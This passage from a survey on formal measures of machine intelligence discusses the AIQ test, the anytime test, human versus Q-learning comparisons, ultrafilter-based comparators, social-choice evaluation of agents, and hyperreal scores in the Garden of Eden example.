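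The order stayed the same under several changes to the reference machine, including tapes with 2, 10 or 20 symbols and a higher limit on computation steps. But these are all variants of one simple machine, whereas Hibbard, and Leike and Hutter, proved their results with machines designed to cause problems. Legg and Veness call their experiment a single data point, but they find it encouraging that BF was the first and only machine they tried.

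Simple environments were common but did not dominate. Almost 40% of the valid programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting and many of those with 30 incomprehensible. Even an incomprehensible environment may not resemble any real task.

### Reproductions and deep learning agents

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiment. His scores for Freq and the three kinds of Q-learning agreed well with the originals, but those for MC-AIXI differed. Changing the number of possible actions also affected the results somewhat, an effect Legg and Veness had not found. He considers the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and to the reference machine. The differences between agents were small, which he thinks may mean that the environments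 are not complex enough. In a review that year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, he still judged AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical test.

Deep reinforcement learning agents use neural networks where the older agents use tables. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two of them, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). Scores differed widely after little training, because both agents started lower than ordinary Q-learning and PPO learned faster than VPG. With enough training, their best scores were comparable to Q-learning's. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the work to a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

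Vadinský and Zeman see their findings as a sign that the test is useful, and it does detect differences in learning speed. But the tie at the top is a problem. A neural network helps when there are too many situations to list in a table, as with the images in a video game. With five symbols on the tape, a table is probably good enough, so a network would have little advantage on the test. If so, a high AIQ doesn't show whether an agent would cope with the complex environments that Silver and colleagues have in mind.

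### The anytime test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wanted a test that an examiner could stop at any moment, with longer tests giving more accurate scores. Simple random sampling of environments is inefficient because the same very simple ones come up repeatedly, and in many of them the agent's actions make no difference. They therefore restrict which environments the test may use.

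An environment has to be *balanced*, which means that every reward lies between −1 and 1 and that an agent acting at random has an expected total reward of 0. Otherwise, a fast agent could build up a high total by acting at random very often. In one example, a white ball and a black ball lie in two of three cells, and a robot presses the button for one cell. It earns 1 if the white ball is there, −1 if the black ball is there, and 0 if the cell is empty. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements, two of which have the white ball in the first cell and none of which has the black ball there. A robot that always presses the first button therefore averages 1/2, and one that always presses the second or the third averages −1/4. A robot that presses buttons at random averages 0, and one that looks for the white ball earns 1 every time.

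An environment also has to be *reward-sensitive*. At every point, at least two sequences of actions, no longer than some fixed number of steps, must lead to different total rewards. This rules out permanent heavens and hells, where the agent gets the same rewards whatever it does. The agent can still make irreversible mistakes, such as going through a door and never getting back, as long as its later choices still affect its rewards. Draughts fails the condition because some positions are lost whatever the player does, but we could fix this by giving a better score for losing later.

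To grade environments by difficulty, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace K with a computable measure. They add the length of the environment's program to the logarithm of the longest time the program takes to respond during a fixed number of interactions. With base-2 logarithms, a 10-bit program that needs up to 1,024 computation steps per response has a complexity of 20. Slow environments are therefore rarer in the sample, so the agent seldom has to wait.

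The test then adapts to the agent, starting at difficulty level 1 with a time limit of one microsecond. In each round, the agent plays a new environment of roughly the current level until time runs out. The test then multiplies the level by 1 + *r*/2, where *r* is the agent's average reward in that round. At level 10, for example, a reward of 0.4 leads to level 12 and a reward of −0.4 to level 8. The time limit grows by half after every round. The examiner can stop the test at any time, and the score is the average reward over all rounds.

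Under the proportional rule, an agent can't gain by collecting high rewards in easy environments, failing slightly on purpose, and then returning to the easy ones. After a reward of 1 has raised the level by half, the agent needs a reward of about −0.67 to bring it back down, and this loss counts towards its score.

The score is linked to the level the agent reaches, though it gives no explicit credit for difficulty. If the rewards are small, an agent needs a total reward of about 6 to climb from level 1 to level 20, and only about 1.4 more to reach level 40. An agent that got stuck at some level would earn no further net reward, so its average would shrink towards zero as the test continued. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect able agents to keep earning rewards, because complex environments contain many simple patterns, but they say this remains to be confirmed for their measure of complexity.

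### Counting the time an agent takes

Legg and Hutter give no credit for efficiency. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that ignoring time makes building an intelligent system seem easier than it is, because exhaustive search becomes acceptable. Their test therefore uses real time and averages the rewards within each round, so that a fast agent can't score higher just by acting more often.

An agent could exploit the averaging by acting at random until it got lucky and then doing nothing for the rest of the round. To prevent this, the test counts fewer actions the longer the agent has been idle. If an agent makes ten moves in the first second of a four-second round and then stops, only the first two count. An agent that stops after a single lucky move gets nothing for it.

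The short early rounds put slow agents at a serious disadvantage. A 20-minute test has time for about 50 rounds, and the first 35 last less than a second each. A person can do almost nothing in them and scores about 0, so even perfect play in the other rounds would give a final score of only about 0.3. The test would have to last about seven weeks for the short rounds to make up just half of the total. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that speed matters less in longer tests, and they allow the examiner to start with a longer time limit if the agent's speed is roughly known, although agents that start with different limits take slightly different tests.

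They also describe a version that limits the number of actions instead of the time. An agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the untimed one is probably slow but intelligent. Using both versions seems more informative than combining speed and ability in one number.

Vaibhav Gavane proposed a measure of real-time intelligence that penalises slow computation more directly. The environment can change at any step of the agent's computation, so an agent that deliberates for too long may choose an action for a situation that has passed. This fits Silver and colleagues' example of the lion that attacks while the agent is still thinking. But once time counts, an agent can't be defined only as a rule that turns histories into actions, because the same program can score higher on a faster computer. The measure therefore has to apply to the program and the hardware together.

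### Giving people and Q-learning the same test

A universal test should be able to put people and machines on the same scale. Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), set out to check whether a prototype of the anytime test did so. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reports the comparison, which used a simplified version of the test with a fixed set of difficulty levels and no credit for speed.

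Each test consisted of seven environments, each with three to nine randomly connected cells. Two computer-controlled figures called Good and Evil moved between the cells in a fixed, repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see all the cells but had to work out which figure was which and where they would go next. The smallest environment lasted 20 steps and the largest 80. All seven together lasted 350 steps, which the researchers expected to take a person about 20 minutes.

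The participants were 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. One person and the Q-learning program took each of the 20 tests. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because showing Evil as a skull would have given them an unfair hint.

| | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |

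The difference between people and Q-learning is not statistically significant (F = 0.461, P = 0.506). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 in favour of people to 0.09 in favour of Q-learning. The study is too small to show that the two perform equally well, but it makes a large human advantage in this test unlikely. Q-learning, a simple algorithm from 1989, would count as "sufficiently powerful" if the cut-off were the average human score.

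Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they conclude that the test fails to reflect the real difference between people and the program. Some of the conditions favoured the program. They had chosen its two main settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions on random environments. They could also reset the program between environments, whereas people carried over whatever they had learned or wrongly assumed.

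One possible explanation is that the tasks were too simple and too short for people to show what they can do. In that case, people should have done relatively better in the larger environments, but the researchers found no sign of this. They also estimated the complexity of each environment by compressing the pattern in which Good and Evil moved. Rewards fell as complexity rose, and the correlation was weaker for people (−0.26) than for Q-learning (−0.44). People may cope better with complexity, but their scores also varied more, which alone would weaken the correlation. Some participants already found the most complex patterns very difficult. Longer trials might even help Q-learning, which needs many steps to learn.

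The other explanation is that the test doesn't measure what makes people intelligent. Good and Evil repeated their patterns regardless of what the player did, so the player had no opponent to understand or outwit, and solving one environment helped little with the next. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the universal distribution is the cause, since it favours simple patterns and leaves little room for rich interaction even in complex environments. They would give more weight to environments that respond to the agent and let it build on what it has learned. Legg and Veness attribute the result to the environments' simple random structure, which they think suits algorithms better than people. They also note that this test differs considerably from Legg and Hutter's measure.

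The evidence favours the second explanation, although only a further experiment could settle it. Making the same patterns longer would probably not help people much, but a series of environments with a common structure might. Familiar tasks do seem to reveal a difference between people and agents. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, found that trained agents do much worse when Atari games are made simpler, while people do not. But a test that rewards familiarity with human games is not neutral between people and machines, and abstract cells and symbols were chosen to make the test neutral.

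## Letting environments vote: ranking agents without scoring them

The Legg-Hutter measure, AIQ and the anytime test all give each agent a score, but sometimes we only want to know which of two agents is better. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proposes a comparator that works like an election, with environments as the voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more total reward in it, or for a tie if both earn the same.

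Alexander assumes that agents and environments are deterministic and that the total reward is always finite. Under these assumptions, no single environment is enough to compare agents. We can run any agent in the environment, record its actions, and build a second agent that repeats them whatever it observes. Both earn the same reward, so a comparison based on this environment alone would rate even a brilliant agent no higher than one that ignores its observations.

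### Why simple majority fails

The obvious way to decide the election is to count votes. For the three agents in the running example, the votes are:

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A |
| B against C | B | B | C | B |
| A against C | A | C | C | C |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Simple majority therefore doesn't produce a ranking, because each agent loses to one of the others. This happens even though each environment ranks the three agents consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among human voters in 1785.

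Giving agents points for their places doesn't help here. The order is A, B, C in E1; B, C, A in E2; and C, A, B in E3. Each agent comes first once, second once and last once, so all three tie.

### Four axioms for majorities

Alexander's solution is to change which sets of environments count as majorities. A set is a majority if its votes alone are enough to win. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, motivate the approach with four axioms:

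- *Properness*: the empty set is not a majority, so nobody wins without votes.
- *Monotonicity*: a majority remains a majority when more environments join it.
- *Maximality*: if a set is not a majority, the environments outside it form one, so one of two candidates always wins.
- *Closure under intersection*: the environments that two majorities have in common also form a majority.

A collection of majorities that satisfies all four axioms is an *ultrafilter*, a device that mathematicians also use to construct the hyperreal numbers.

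Simple majority among three environments satisfies the first three axioms but not closure under intersection. E1 and E2 form a majority, as do E1 and E3, but the two sets share only E1, which has one vote out of three. This axiom isn't normally required of elections, but Alexander and Pedersen require it because it rules out cycles.

Suppose A beats B because a majority X of environments votes for A, and B beats C because a majority Y votes for B. In every environment in both X and Y, A earns more than B and B earns more than C, so A earns more than C. By closure under intersection, these environments form a majority. A may also earn more than C in other environments, but by monotonicity the set is still a majority when they are added, so A beats C overall.

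In the running example, this argument fails at the intersection step. A beats B in E1 and E3, and B beats C in E1 and E2. Only E1 is in both sets. A beats C there by 0.9 to 0.3, but E1 alone is not a majority.

The axioms also guarantee exactly one verdict for any two agents. If neither the environments that favour A nor those that favour B form a majority, then by maximality the complements of both sets are majorities. The overlap of these complements, which is the set of environments where A and B tie, is then also a majority, so the verdict is a tie.

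### From three environments to infinitely many

With only three environments, the axioms always produce a dictator, meaning one environment whose vote decides every comparison. If neither E1 nor E2 is a majority by itself, then by maximality E2 and E3 together form a majority, and so do E1 and E3. The overlap of these two majorities is E3, so E3 is a majority by itself.

If E1 is the dictator, the ranking is A, B, C. If E2 is, it is B, C, A, and if E3 is, it is C, A, B. Each agent is best under one of the three possible ultrafilters. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of environments, because we can keep intersecting majorities until only one environment is left.

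With infinitely many environments, this process needn't end. In a *free* ultrafilter, no single environment is a majority, so a comparator based on one has no dictator. Free ultrafilters exist on every infinite set.

But ruling out a dictator doesn't determine which agent is best. Suppose every environment gives A, B and C the same rewards as E1, E2 or E3, and there are infinitely many different environments of each type. By the axioms, exactly one of the three types forms a majority, and that type decides the ranking. For each type, there is a free ultrafilter that makes it the majority, so we again get three possible rankings, each with a different winner.

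### Arrow's theorem

The problem with finitely many environments is an instance of a famous result about elections. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with a finite number of voters and at least three candidates, no method can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into an overall ranking while satisfying all of the following conditions:

- *Unanimity*: if every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the overall ranking.
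- *Independence*: the overall order of two candidates depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- *No dictator*: there is no voter whose preferences always prevail.

For agents, independence means that adding a new agent never changes the order of two existing ones. Giving points for places violates this. Suppose we add an agent D that earns 0.5 in E1, 0.05 in E2 and 0.25 in E3. D does worse than A in all three environments but beats C in E1 and B in E3. The average place is now 2 for A and about 2.33 for B and C, so adding D has broken the three-way tie in A's favour.

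Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to infinitely many voters. The economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that every method satisfying Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions then corresponds to an ultrafilter, and that the method has no dictator exactly when the ultrafilter is free.

Arrow's theorem, like its infinite version, assumes that voters can have any combination of preferences, but an environment's votes on different agents are connected. For example, how an environment votes on two agents can restrict how it votes on agents that partly copy them. Alexander acknowledges that other methods may therefore exist, but he expects the connections to be too complicated to exploit.

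### Teams and quitters

Alexander defined his comparators mainly because he could prove theorems about them. He wanted to use facts about some agents to derive facts about modified versions of those agents.

Suppose we combine agents A and B into a team that acts like A if the first observation is an even number and like B if it is odd. Alexander proves that if A is better than A′ and B is better than B′, then the team of A and B is better than the team of A′ and B′. By maximality, either the environments that start with an even number or those that start with an odd number form a majority. If it is the even ones, the teams act like A and A′ in a majority of environments, so the first team is better because A is better than A′.

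This can fail if we average rewards, even though it may seem too obvious to need a proof. Suppose there are two equally weighted environments, one starting with an even number and the other with an odd number.

| | Even | Odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| A′ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B′ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Team of A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Team of A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

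A and B have much higher averages than their rivals, but their team loses because it uses each of them in the wrong environment. Alexander left open whether his theorem holds for the Legg-Hutter measure. It can't hold for every reference machine, because we could construct one, much as Hibbard did, that gives nearly all the weight to two environments like these.

Another theorem about teams, which is harder to accept, says that a team that acts like A in some environments and like B in all the others is always exactly as good as A or exactly as good as B. Suppose A is superb at half of all tasks and hopeless at the rest, and B is the reverse. A team that always picks the right member would be superb at everything, but the comparator rates it level with one of its members because it treats one half of the tasks as a majority and ignores the other half. Alexander concedes that his comparators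 may be a rather monolithic approximation of real intelligence.

He also considers agents that quit, such as a version of an agent A that does nothing once it has collected a total reward of 1. If doing nothing always earns 0 and no reward is ever negative, the modified agent can't earn more than A in any environment, so the comparator never ranks it above A. If rewards can be negative, the modified agent may do better because it stops before it incurs them. Which agent is better then seems to depend on how much risk we are willing to take. Under a numerical measure, the answer depends on the weights, and under an ultrafilter, it depends on which sets of environments count as majorities. Neither answer follows from the idea of intelligence.

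### Objections to the comparator

Logicians have shown that, in a precise sense, no explicit example of a free ultrafilter exists. If we number the environments, the axioms require either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered ones to be a majority, but they don't determine which. We face the same choice for every other way of splitting the environments in two, and all the choices have to be consistent with each other. The proof that this is possible doesn't provide a rule for making the choices.

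Alexander accepts that his comparators are useless for concrete calculations. The problem is worse than with the Legg-Hutter measure, where we can at least specify the reference machine and estimate the score from a sample. With a free ultrafilter, we can't specify which comparator we are using. Alexander sees some advantage in this, since it partly vindicates scholars who believe that nobody can define intelligence.

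Testing the agents in more environments wouldn't help much, however many we tried. Because no single environment is a majority, all the others together form one. By closure under intersection, we can leave out any finite number of environments and still have a majority. If the list contains no repeats, success in a trillion environments therefore doesn't affect the verdict. Alexander criticises the Legg-Hutter measure for depending almost entirely on simple environments, but his own proposal goes to the other extreme, because a free ultrafilter gives no weight to any finite collection of environments. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent can cope with the real world probably cares about some such collection.

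The comparator also ignores margins. In E3, A beats B by 0.3 to 0.2 and C beats B by 1.0 to 0.2, and each win counts as one vote. Alexander replies that the size of a reward means little, because for any environment there is another that is identical except that all rewards are 10,000 times as large. This is a good reply when the scales are arbitrary, as when one game awards points in ones and another in thousands. It is less convincing when all rewards share a scale from 0 to 1 and 1 means complete success. We may well prefer an agent that loses narrowly in slightly more than half of the environments and wins by a large margin in the rest.

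A comparator doesn't provide a cut-off for "sufficiently powerful" either, but we could use it to define one by choosing a benchmark agent. An agent would count as sufficiently powerful if it ranked at least as high as the benchmark. Which agents qualified would then depend on the ultrafilter.

### Translating between versions of reinforcement learning

Researchers formalise reinforcement learning in different ways, and it isn't obvious that a better agent in one version remains better in another. In some versions, the agent acts first, while in others it first receives an observation. Suppose we want to run an agent that was built to act first in an environment that starts with an observation. Discarding that observation can make even a brilliant agent fail. For example, Alexander and Pedersen describe an environment whose first observation is the key to a code used in all later messages.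 It is better to pass on every observation one step late, so that the agent eventually sees all of them.

Alexander and Pedersen define a general kind of translation called a transformation. Suppose a laboratory builds agents for one version, and a factory has environments from another. The transformation translates the laboratory's agents into the factory's version, and the factory's environments into the laboratory's version. It must preserve order, so in each factory environment, one translated agent earns more than another exactly when the first agent's original earns more than the second's in the translated environment. For example, if one version allows only even rewards and the other allows all whole numbers, we can translate in both directions by doubling or halving the rewards.

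If there is a transformation, an ultrafilter on the factory's environments gives us one on the laboratory's. We count a set of laboratory environments as a majority if it contains the translations of some factory majority. Alexander and Pedersen prove that the two comparators agree, so if the laboratory announces a better agent, the factory gets a better agent too. They could not prove a similar theorem for the Legg-Hutter measure.

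In a later workshop version of the paper, Alexander and Pedersen consider four versions of reinforcement learning, in which agents and environments are each either deterministic or random. Practitioners use all four, while most of the theory assumes that agents and environments are both random. Alexander and Pedersen write that it would be scandalous if the versions were not all equivalent. They restrict rewards to whole numbers and conclude that no two versions can be translated into each other by the kind of transformation they consider.

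Some translations are easy in one direction. For example, a deterministic agent is a random agent that chooses one action with probability 1. The other direction is difficult because we can mix random agents. Suppose the laboratory's agents may act randomly, while everything in the factory is deterministic. A transformation has to include at least two agents whose translations earn different totals in some factory environment, say 2 and 5. Mixing the two original agents in different proportions gives infinitely many agents with different expected rewards between those of the originals. Their translations would all need different totals between 2 and 5, but deterministic agents in a deterministic environment can only earn whole numbers, which leaves only 3 and 4.

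The conclusion about random environments seems doubtful, because the definition allows a transformation to translate very different agents into the same one. Suppose that all agents are deterministic and only the factory's environments are random. If an agent responds to a certain first observation by pressing the left button, we translate it into "always press left". We translate every other agent into "always press right". For each factory environment, we then construct a deterministic one that starts with this observation. It gives a reward of 1 for the first press if the agent chooses the button that does better on average in the factory environment, and 0 otherwise, including when the buttons do equally well.

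This trick preserves the order of the agents in every environment, so it satisfies the definition, but it discards almost everything that distinguishes them. The other direction is easy because deterministic environments are a special case of random ones. So the two versions can be translated both ways unless we tighten the definition. Another version of the paper requires that an agent's past actions not completely determine its future ones, which would exclude the trick.

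Even where the argument works, it shows only that one kind of translation is impossible. A transformation is enough to preserve the order of agents, but Alexander and Pedersen don't show that it is necessary. They also don't know whether their results hold for fractional rewards, which are common in practice. Still, "sufficiently powerful" may mean different things in different versions of reinforcement learning, and researchers often don't say which version they are using.

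### Voting over a finite set of tasks

Practical evaluations use a finite number of tasks, so free ultrafilters are unavailable and Arrow's theorem applies. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) accept that every voting method has some drawback and ask which properties matter most for comparing agents. They treat each task as a voter and use only its ranking of the agents, so they can combine tasks with completely different scales, such as a race and a tennis match.

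They compare voting with Elo, the rating system from chess, which predicts the result of a match from the difference between two ratings. Elo can't represent a cycle, so in rock-paper-scissors it gives all three moves the same rating and predicts that each wins half the time against the others. Near-copies of an agent can also distort the ratings. In one example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If ten copies of B take part, Elo predicts that A will beat C only about 63% of the time.

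Lanctot and colleagues want a voting method with three properties. An agent that beats every other agent head to head should win. If two separate sets of tasks produce the same winner, combining them shouldn't change the winner. And adding near-copies of an agent shouldn't change the ranking of the others. No deterministic voting method has both of the first two properties, so the evaluator has to choose between them or use a method that returns probabilities.

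Lanctot and colleagues recommend *maximal lotteries*, which give each agent a probability and have all three properties. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each name an agent. The player whose agent wins more tasks gains the difference in points, and the other player loses as many. The maximal lottery is the best random strategy for this game. If one agent beats all the others, a player should always name it, so its probability is 1. In the running example, the game is the same as rock-paper-scissors, so A, B and C each get a probability of 1/3. These equal probabilities don't identify a best agent, but they show the cycle, which an average would hide. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the agents with positive probability and repeat the calculation for the rest.

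The evaluator can give important tasks extra votes. If E1 gets two votes, A beats B three to one and ties with C, so no agent beats A any longer. The weights matter as much as in a numerical score, but they don't have to compensate for differences in scale.

Lanctot and colleagues report that their approach predicted outcomes better than Elo in a complex seven-player game. The comparison is useful evidence because it tests the ranking against results, whereas the three properties only show that a method is consistent.

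Voting methods can still produce different rankings on real data. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest between language-model agents in situations where their interests partly conflict. Maximal lotteries and two other voting methods identified the same agent as a top contender. But the agent that maximal lotteries placed second came sixth under Copeland's method, which ranks agents by their head-to-head results. Counting each run of a match as a separate election produced another winner. When the six finalists played each other directly, all the methods produced the same leading agents in the same order.

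Cycles are also common in practice. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studies a collection of tests covering 57 academic subjects, with measurements such as accuracy, speed and output length as the voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two measurements to one. By searching through groups of three measurements, the researchers found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Ranking the models by average place avoids cycles but violates independence. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already on the list, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 subjects.

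Gordienko and colleagues also look for conditions under which majority voting works. One is that the models can be arranged in a line so that each measurement has a best point on the line, and models do worse the further they are from it in either direction. For instance, if the models run from small and fast to large and accurate, speed might be best at one end and accuracy at the other. When this condition holds, majority voting produces a consistent ranking. The researchers tested 3,486 combinations of models and measurements, and the condition held for every subject in 1,426 of them, about 41%.

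The running example doesn't meet this condition. With three agents in a line, the middle one can't come last, because any environment that ranks one end first must rank the middle above the other end. But C comes last in E1, A in E2 and B in E3, so none of the three can be in the middle.

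## The Garden of Eden example: are real numbers enough?

The Legg-Hutter measure and its computable variants score an agent with a real number, an ordinary number that we can write as a decimal. In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen (2024) question whether real numbers are fine-grained enough. They describe two agents that get exactly the same Legg-Hutter score on a certain reference machine, even though one is far more careful than the other.

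### Two sinners with the same score

The agents live forever in a Garden of Eden where one action is forbidden. An agent gets a reward of 1 at the start and −1 the first time it takes the forbidden action. All other rewards are 0. Its total reward is therefore 1 if it never takes that action and 0 if it ever does.

One agent takes the forbidden action with probability 1% on every turn, and the other with probability 99%. If an agent takes the action with probability *q* per turn, the probability that it has not yet done so after *n* turns is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is also its expected total reward up to that point.

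| Turns | 1% agent | 99% agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 10^(−20) |
| 100 | 0.366 | 10^(−200) |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10^(−2,000) |
| Endless run | 0 | 0 |

Over an endless run, both agents have an expected total reward of 0, as does any agent that sins with the same positive probability on every turn. In a talk on the paper, Alexander and Pedersen use the example of an agent that sins with probability 0.0001% on each turn. Its expected total reward is about 0.37 after a million turns, but 0 in the limit. An agent's expected total reward stays above 0 if its probability of sinning falls quickly enough. For example, if the probabilities on successive turns are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has a 50% chance of never sinning, so its expected total reward is 0.5.

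So far the tie concerns only one environment. To extend it to the whole score, Alexander and Pedersen start with one of the symmetric machines that Alexander and Hutter proposed. They build a new machine on which the program "1" produces the Garden and "01" produces the Garden's mirror image. Every other program is "001" followed by a program for the old machine. The Garden now has a weight of 1/2 and its mirror image a weight of 1/4. Programs for all other environments become three bits longer, so each still has the same weight as its mirror image.

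Neither agent reacts to rewards, so its gains and losses in mirror-image environments cancel, as they do on a symmetric machine. Only the Garden and its own mirror image, whose weights differ, contribute to the score:

Υ = V/2 − V/4 = V/4,

where V is the agent's expected total reward in the Garden. An agent that always takes the same permitted action scores 1/4, and both sinners score 0. Yet the Garden is the only environment that affects their scores, and the 1% agent is ahead there after any finite number of turns.

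Alexander and Pedersen do not see this as a condemnation of the Legg-Hutter measure, which they compare to the mathematical notion of length. As sets of points on a line, the whole numbers and the even numbers both have length 0, although the whole numbers include all the even numbers.

### Hyperreal scores

They solve this with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. We can build them from endless lists of real numbers. The list 5, 5, 5, ... stands for the number 5. The list 1, 2, 3, ... stands for an infinite number, because it eventually overtakes every constant list. The list 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... stands for an infinitesimal, a number greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. We add and multiply lists position by position.

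We compare two lists position by position, much as Alexander's comparator compares two agents environment by environment. A free ultrafilter specifies which sets of positions count as majorities. The list with the larger entry in a majority of positions represents the larger number, and two lists that agree in a majority of positions represent the same number.

The ordinary Legg-Hutter score uses only the limit that an agent's expected total reward approaches in each environment. The hyperreal score keeps the whole history. For every *n*, we calculate the weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards after *n* turns, and the list of these sums is the score. On the special machine, the lists after one, two and three turns begin as follows:

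- 1% agent: 0.2475, 0.2450, 0.2426, ...
- 99% agent: 0.0025, 0.000025, 0.00000025, ...

Both scores are positive infinitesimals. The 1% agent is ahead at every position, so it scores higher whichever free ultrafilter we use. The method requires a narrower class of environments, in which every agent's expected running total stays within the range from −1 to 1, because otherwise the sums might not converge.

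Alexander and Pedersen prove that the hyperreal score differs from the ordinary one by at most an infinitesimal, so it can only break ties between agents with the same ordinary score. Hyperreal numbers therefore can't settle the order of agents A, B and C, which changed with the reference machine.

The tie-breaker is also arbitrary in some cases. Suppose two agents have the same ordinary score, but one is ahead after every odd turn and the other after every even turn, by ever smaller margins. Which agent counts as better then depends on the ultrafilter, and nobody can specify a free ultrafilter. A simpler rule would be to prefer an agent that is ahead from some turn onwards. It separates the two sinners without hyperreal numbers and leaves the alternating agents tied, which seems more sensible.

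### Discounting also separates the agents

If we discount rewards by a factor γ per turn, a sin on turn *k* costs γ^*k* instead of 1. An agent that sins with probability *q* per turn then has an expected reward of

1 − Σ *q*(1 − *q*)^(*k*−1) γ^*k* = (1 − γ) / (1 − (1 − *q*)γ),

where the sum runs over all turns *k* from 1 onwards. With γ = 0.99, this is about 0.50 for the 1% agent and 0.01 for the 99% agent. The 1% agent comes out ahead for every γ between 0 and 1, so in this example it doesn't even matter which discount factor we choose.

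Alexander and Pedersen acknowledge that discounting would remove the paradox, and that one could treat the paradox as an argument for discounting. They reply that Legg and Hutter had good reasons to avoid a limited horizon and an arbitrary γ.

According to *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a 2006 paper by Legg and Hutter, discounting has two distinct effects. It keeps the total reward finite, and it makes early rewards count for more. The total in the Garden is finite anyway, so only the preference for early rewards separates the two sinners. The same preference can produce a bad ranking. Suppose one agent sins with probability 10% on the first turn and never afterwards, while another behaves perfectly for 499 turns and is certain to sin on the 500th. Without discounting, their expected rewards are 0.9 and 0. With γ = 0.99, they are about 0.90 and 0.99, so the agent that is certain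 to sin ranks higher. A γ closer to 1 corrects this case, but the problem returns if the second agent waits longer to sin.

Legg and Hutter also considered multiplying the *i*-th reward by 1/*i*², which removes the need to choose γ. They found this more promising, but a sin on the 500th turn would still barely reduce the agent's weighted total reward.

We could also leave discounting to the environments, as *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) does, following Legg and Hutter. For example, a garden could close with probability 1% before each turn and, when it closes, pay 1 to an agent that has not yet sinned. The two agents' expected rewards are again about 0.50 and 0.01, without any discount factor in the measure. The total reward never exceeds 1, so the Legg-Hutter sum already includes this garden. On Alexander and Pedersen's machine, the garden has no effect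 because its mirror image has exactly the same weight. If we build the same kind of machine around the closing garden instead, the agents score about 0.126 and 0.003.

The tie therefore seems to depend on the choice of machine more than on a shortage of real numbers.

### The other objections

Alexander and Pedersen expect readers to object that their machine is too contrived. They conjecture that similar paradoxes occur on more familiar machines, but they can't give an example because the infinite sum is intractable. For these two agents to tie on an ordinary machine, their advantages and disadvantages across infinitely many environments would have to balance exactly. A tie would also be less clearly wrong, since some of those environments would reward the action forbidden in the Garden.

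Both agents eventually sin with probability 100%, so one could ask why we should prefer the 1% agent. Alexander and Pedersen answer that probability 100% is not certainty. Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 determines what happens on each turn, so that the 1% agent sins if the number is below 0.01 and the 99% agent sins if it is below 0.99. Any endless sequence of numbers that keeps the 99% agent innocent also keeps the 1% agent innocent, but some sequences keep only the 1% agent innocent. (The paper prints this relation in reverse.) They add that in practice nobody runs an agent forever, and the 1% agent is better over any finite run. This second answer is more convincing, but it supports finite trials, like those of the AIQ test, at least as much as it supports hyperreal numbers.

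They answer the complaint that nobody can calculate a score that depends on a free ultrafilter by pointing out that nobody can compute the ordinary Legg-Hutter score either. Simulating many finite runs would show the 1% agent ahead, which agrees with the hyperreal score and not with the ordinary one. But the ordinary score is at least a definite number once we fix the machine and the class of environments.

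### The Archimedean trap

However many times we add the 99% agent's hyperreal score to itself, the sum never reaches the 1% agent's score. Real numbers, by contrast, have the Archimedean property, which means that if we keep adding the same positive real number, however small, we eventually pass any other real number. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) argues that this property makes real numbers unsuitable for measuring some things.

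Suppose there is an endless series of objects, each significantly better than the one before, and another object that is significantly better than all of them. If "significantly better" means a score difference of at least 1, the series might get the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whatever score we give the best object, the series eventually passes it. We can keep the series below 1 with the scores 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, but then the differences shrink until they no longer look significant.

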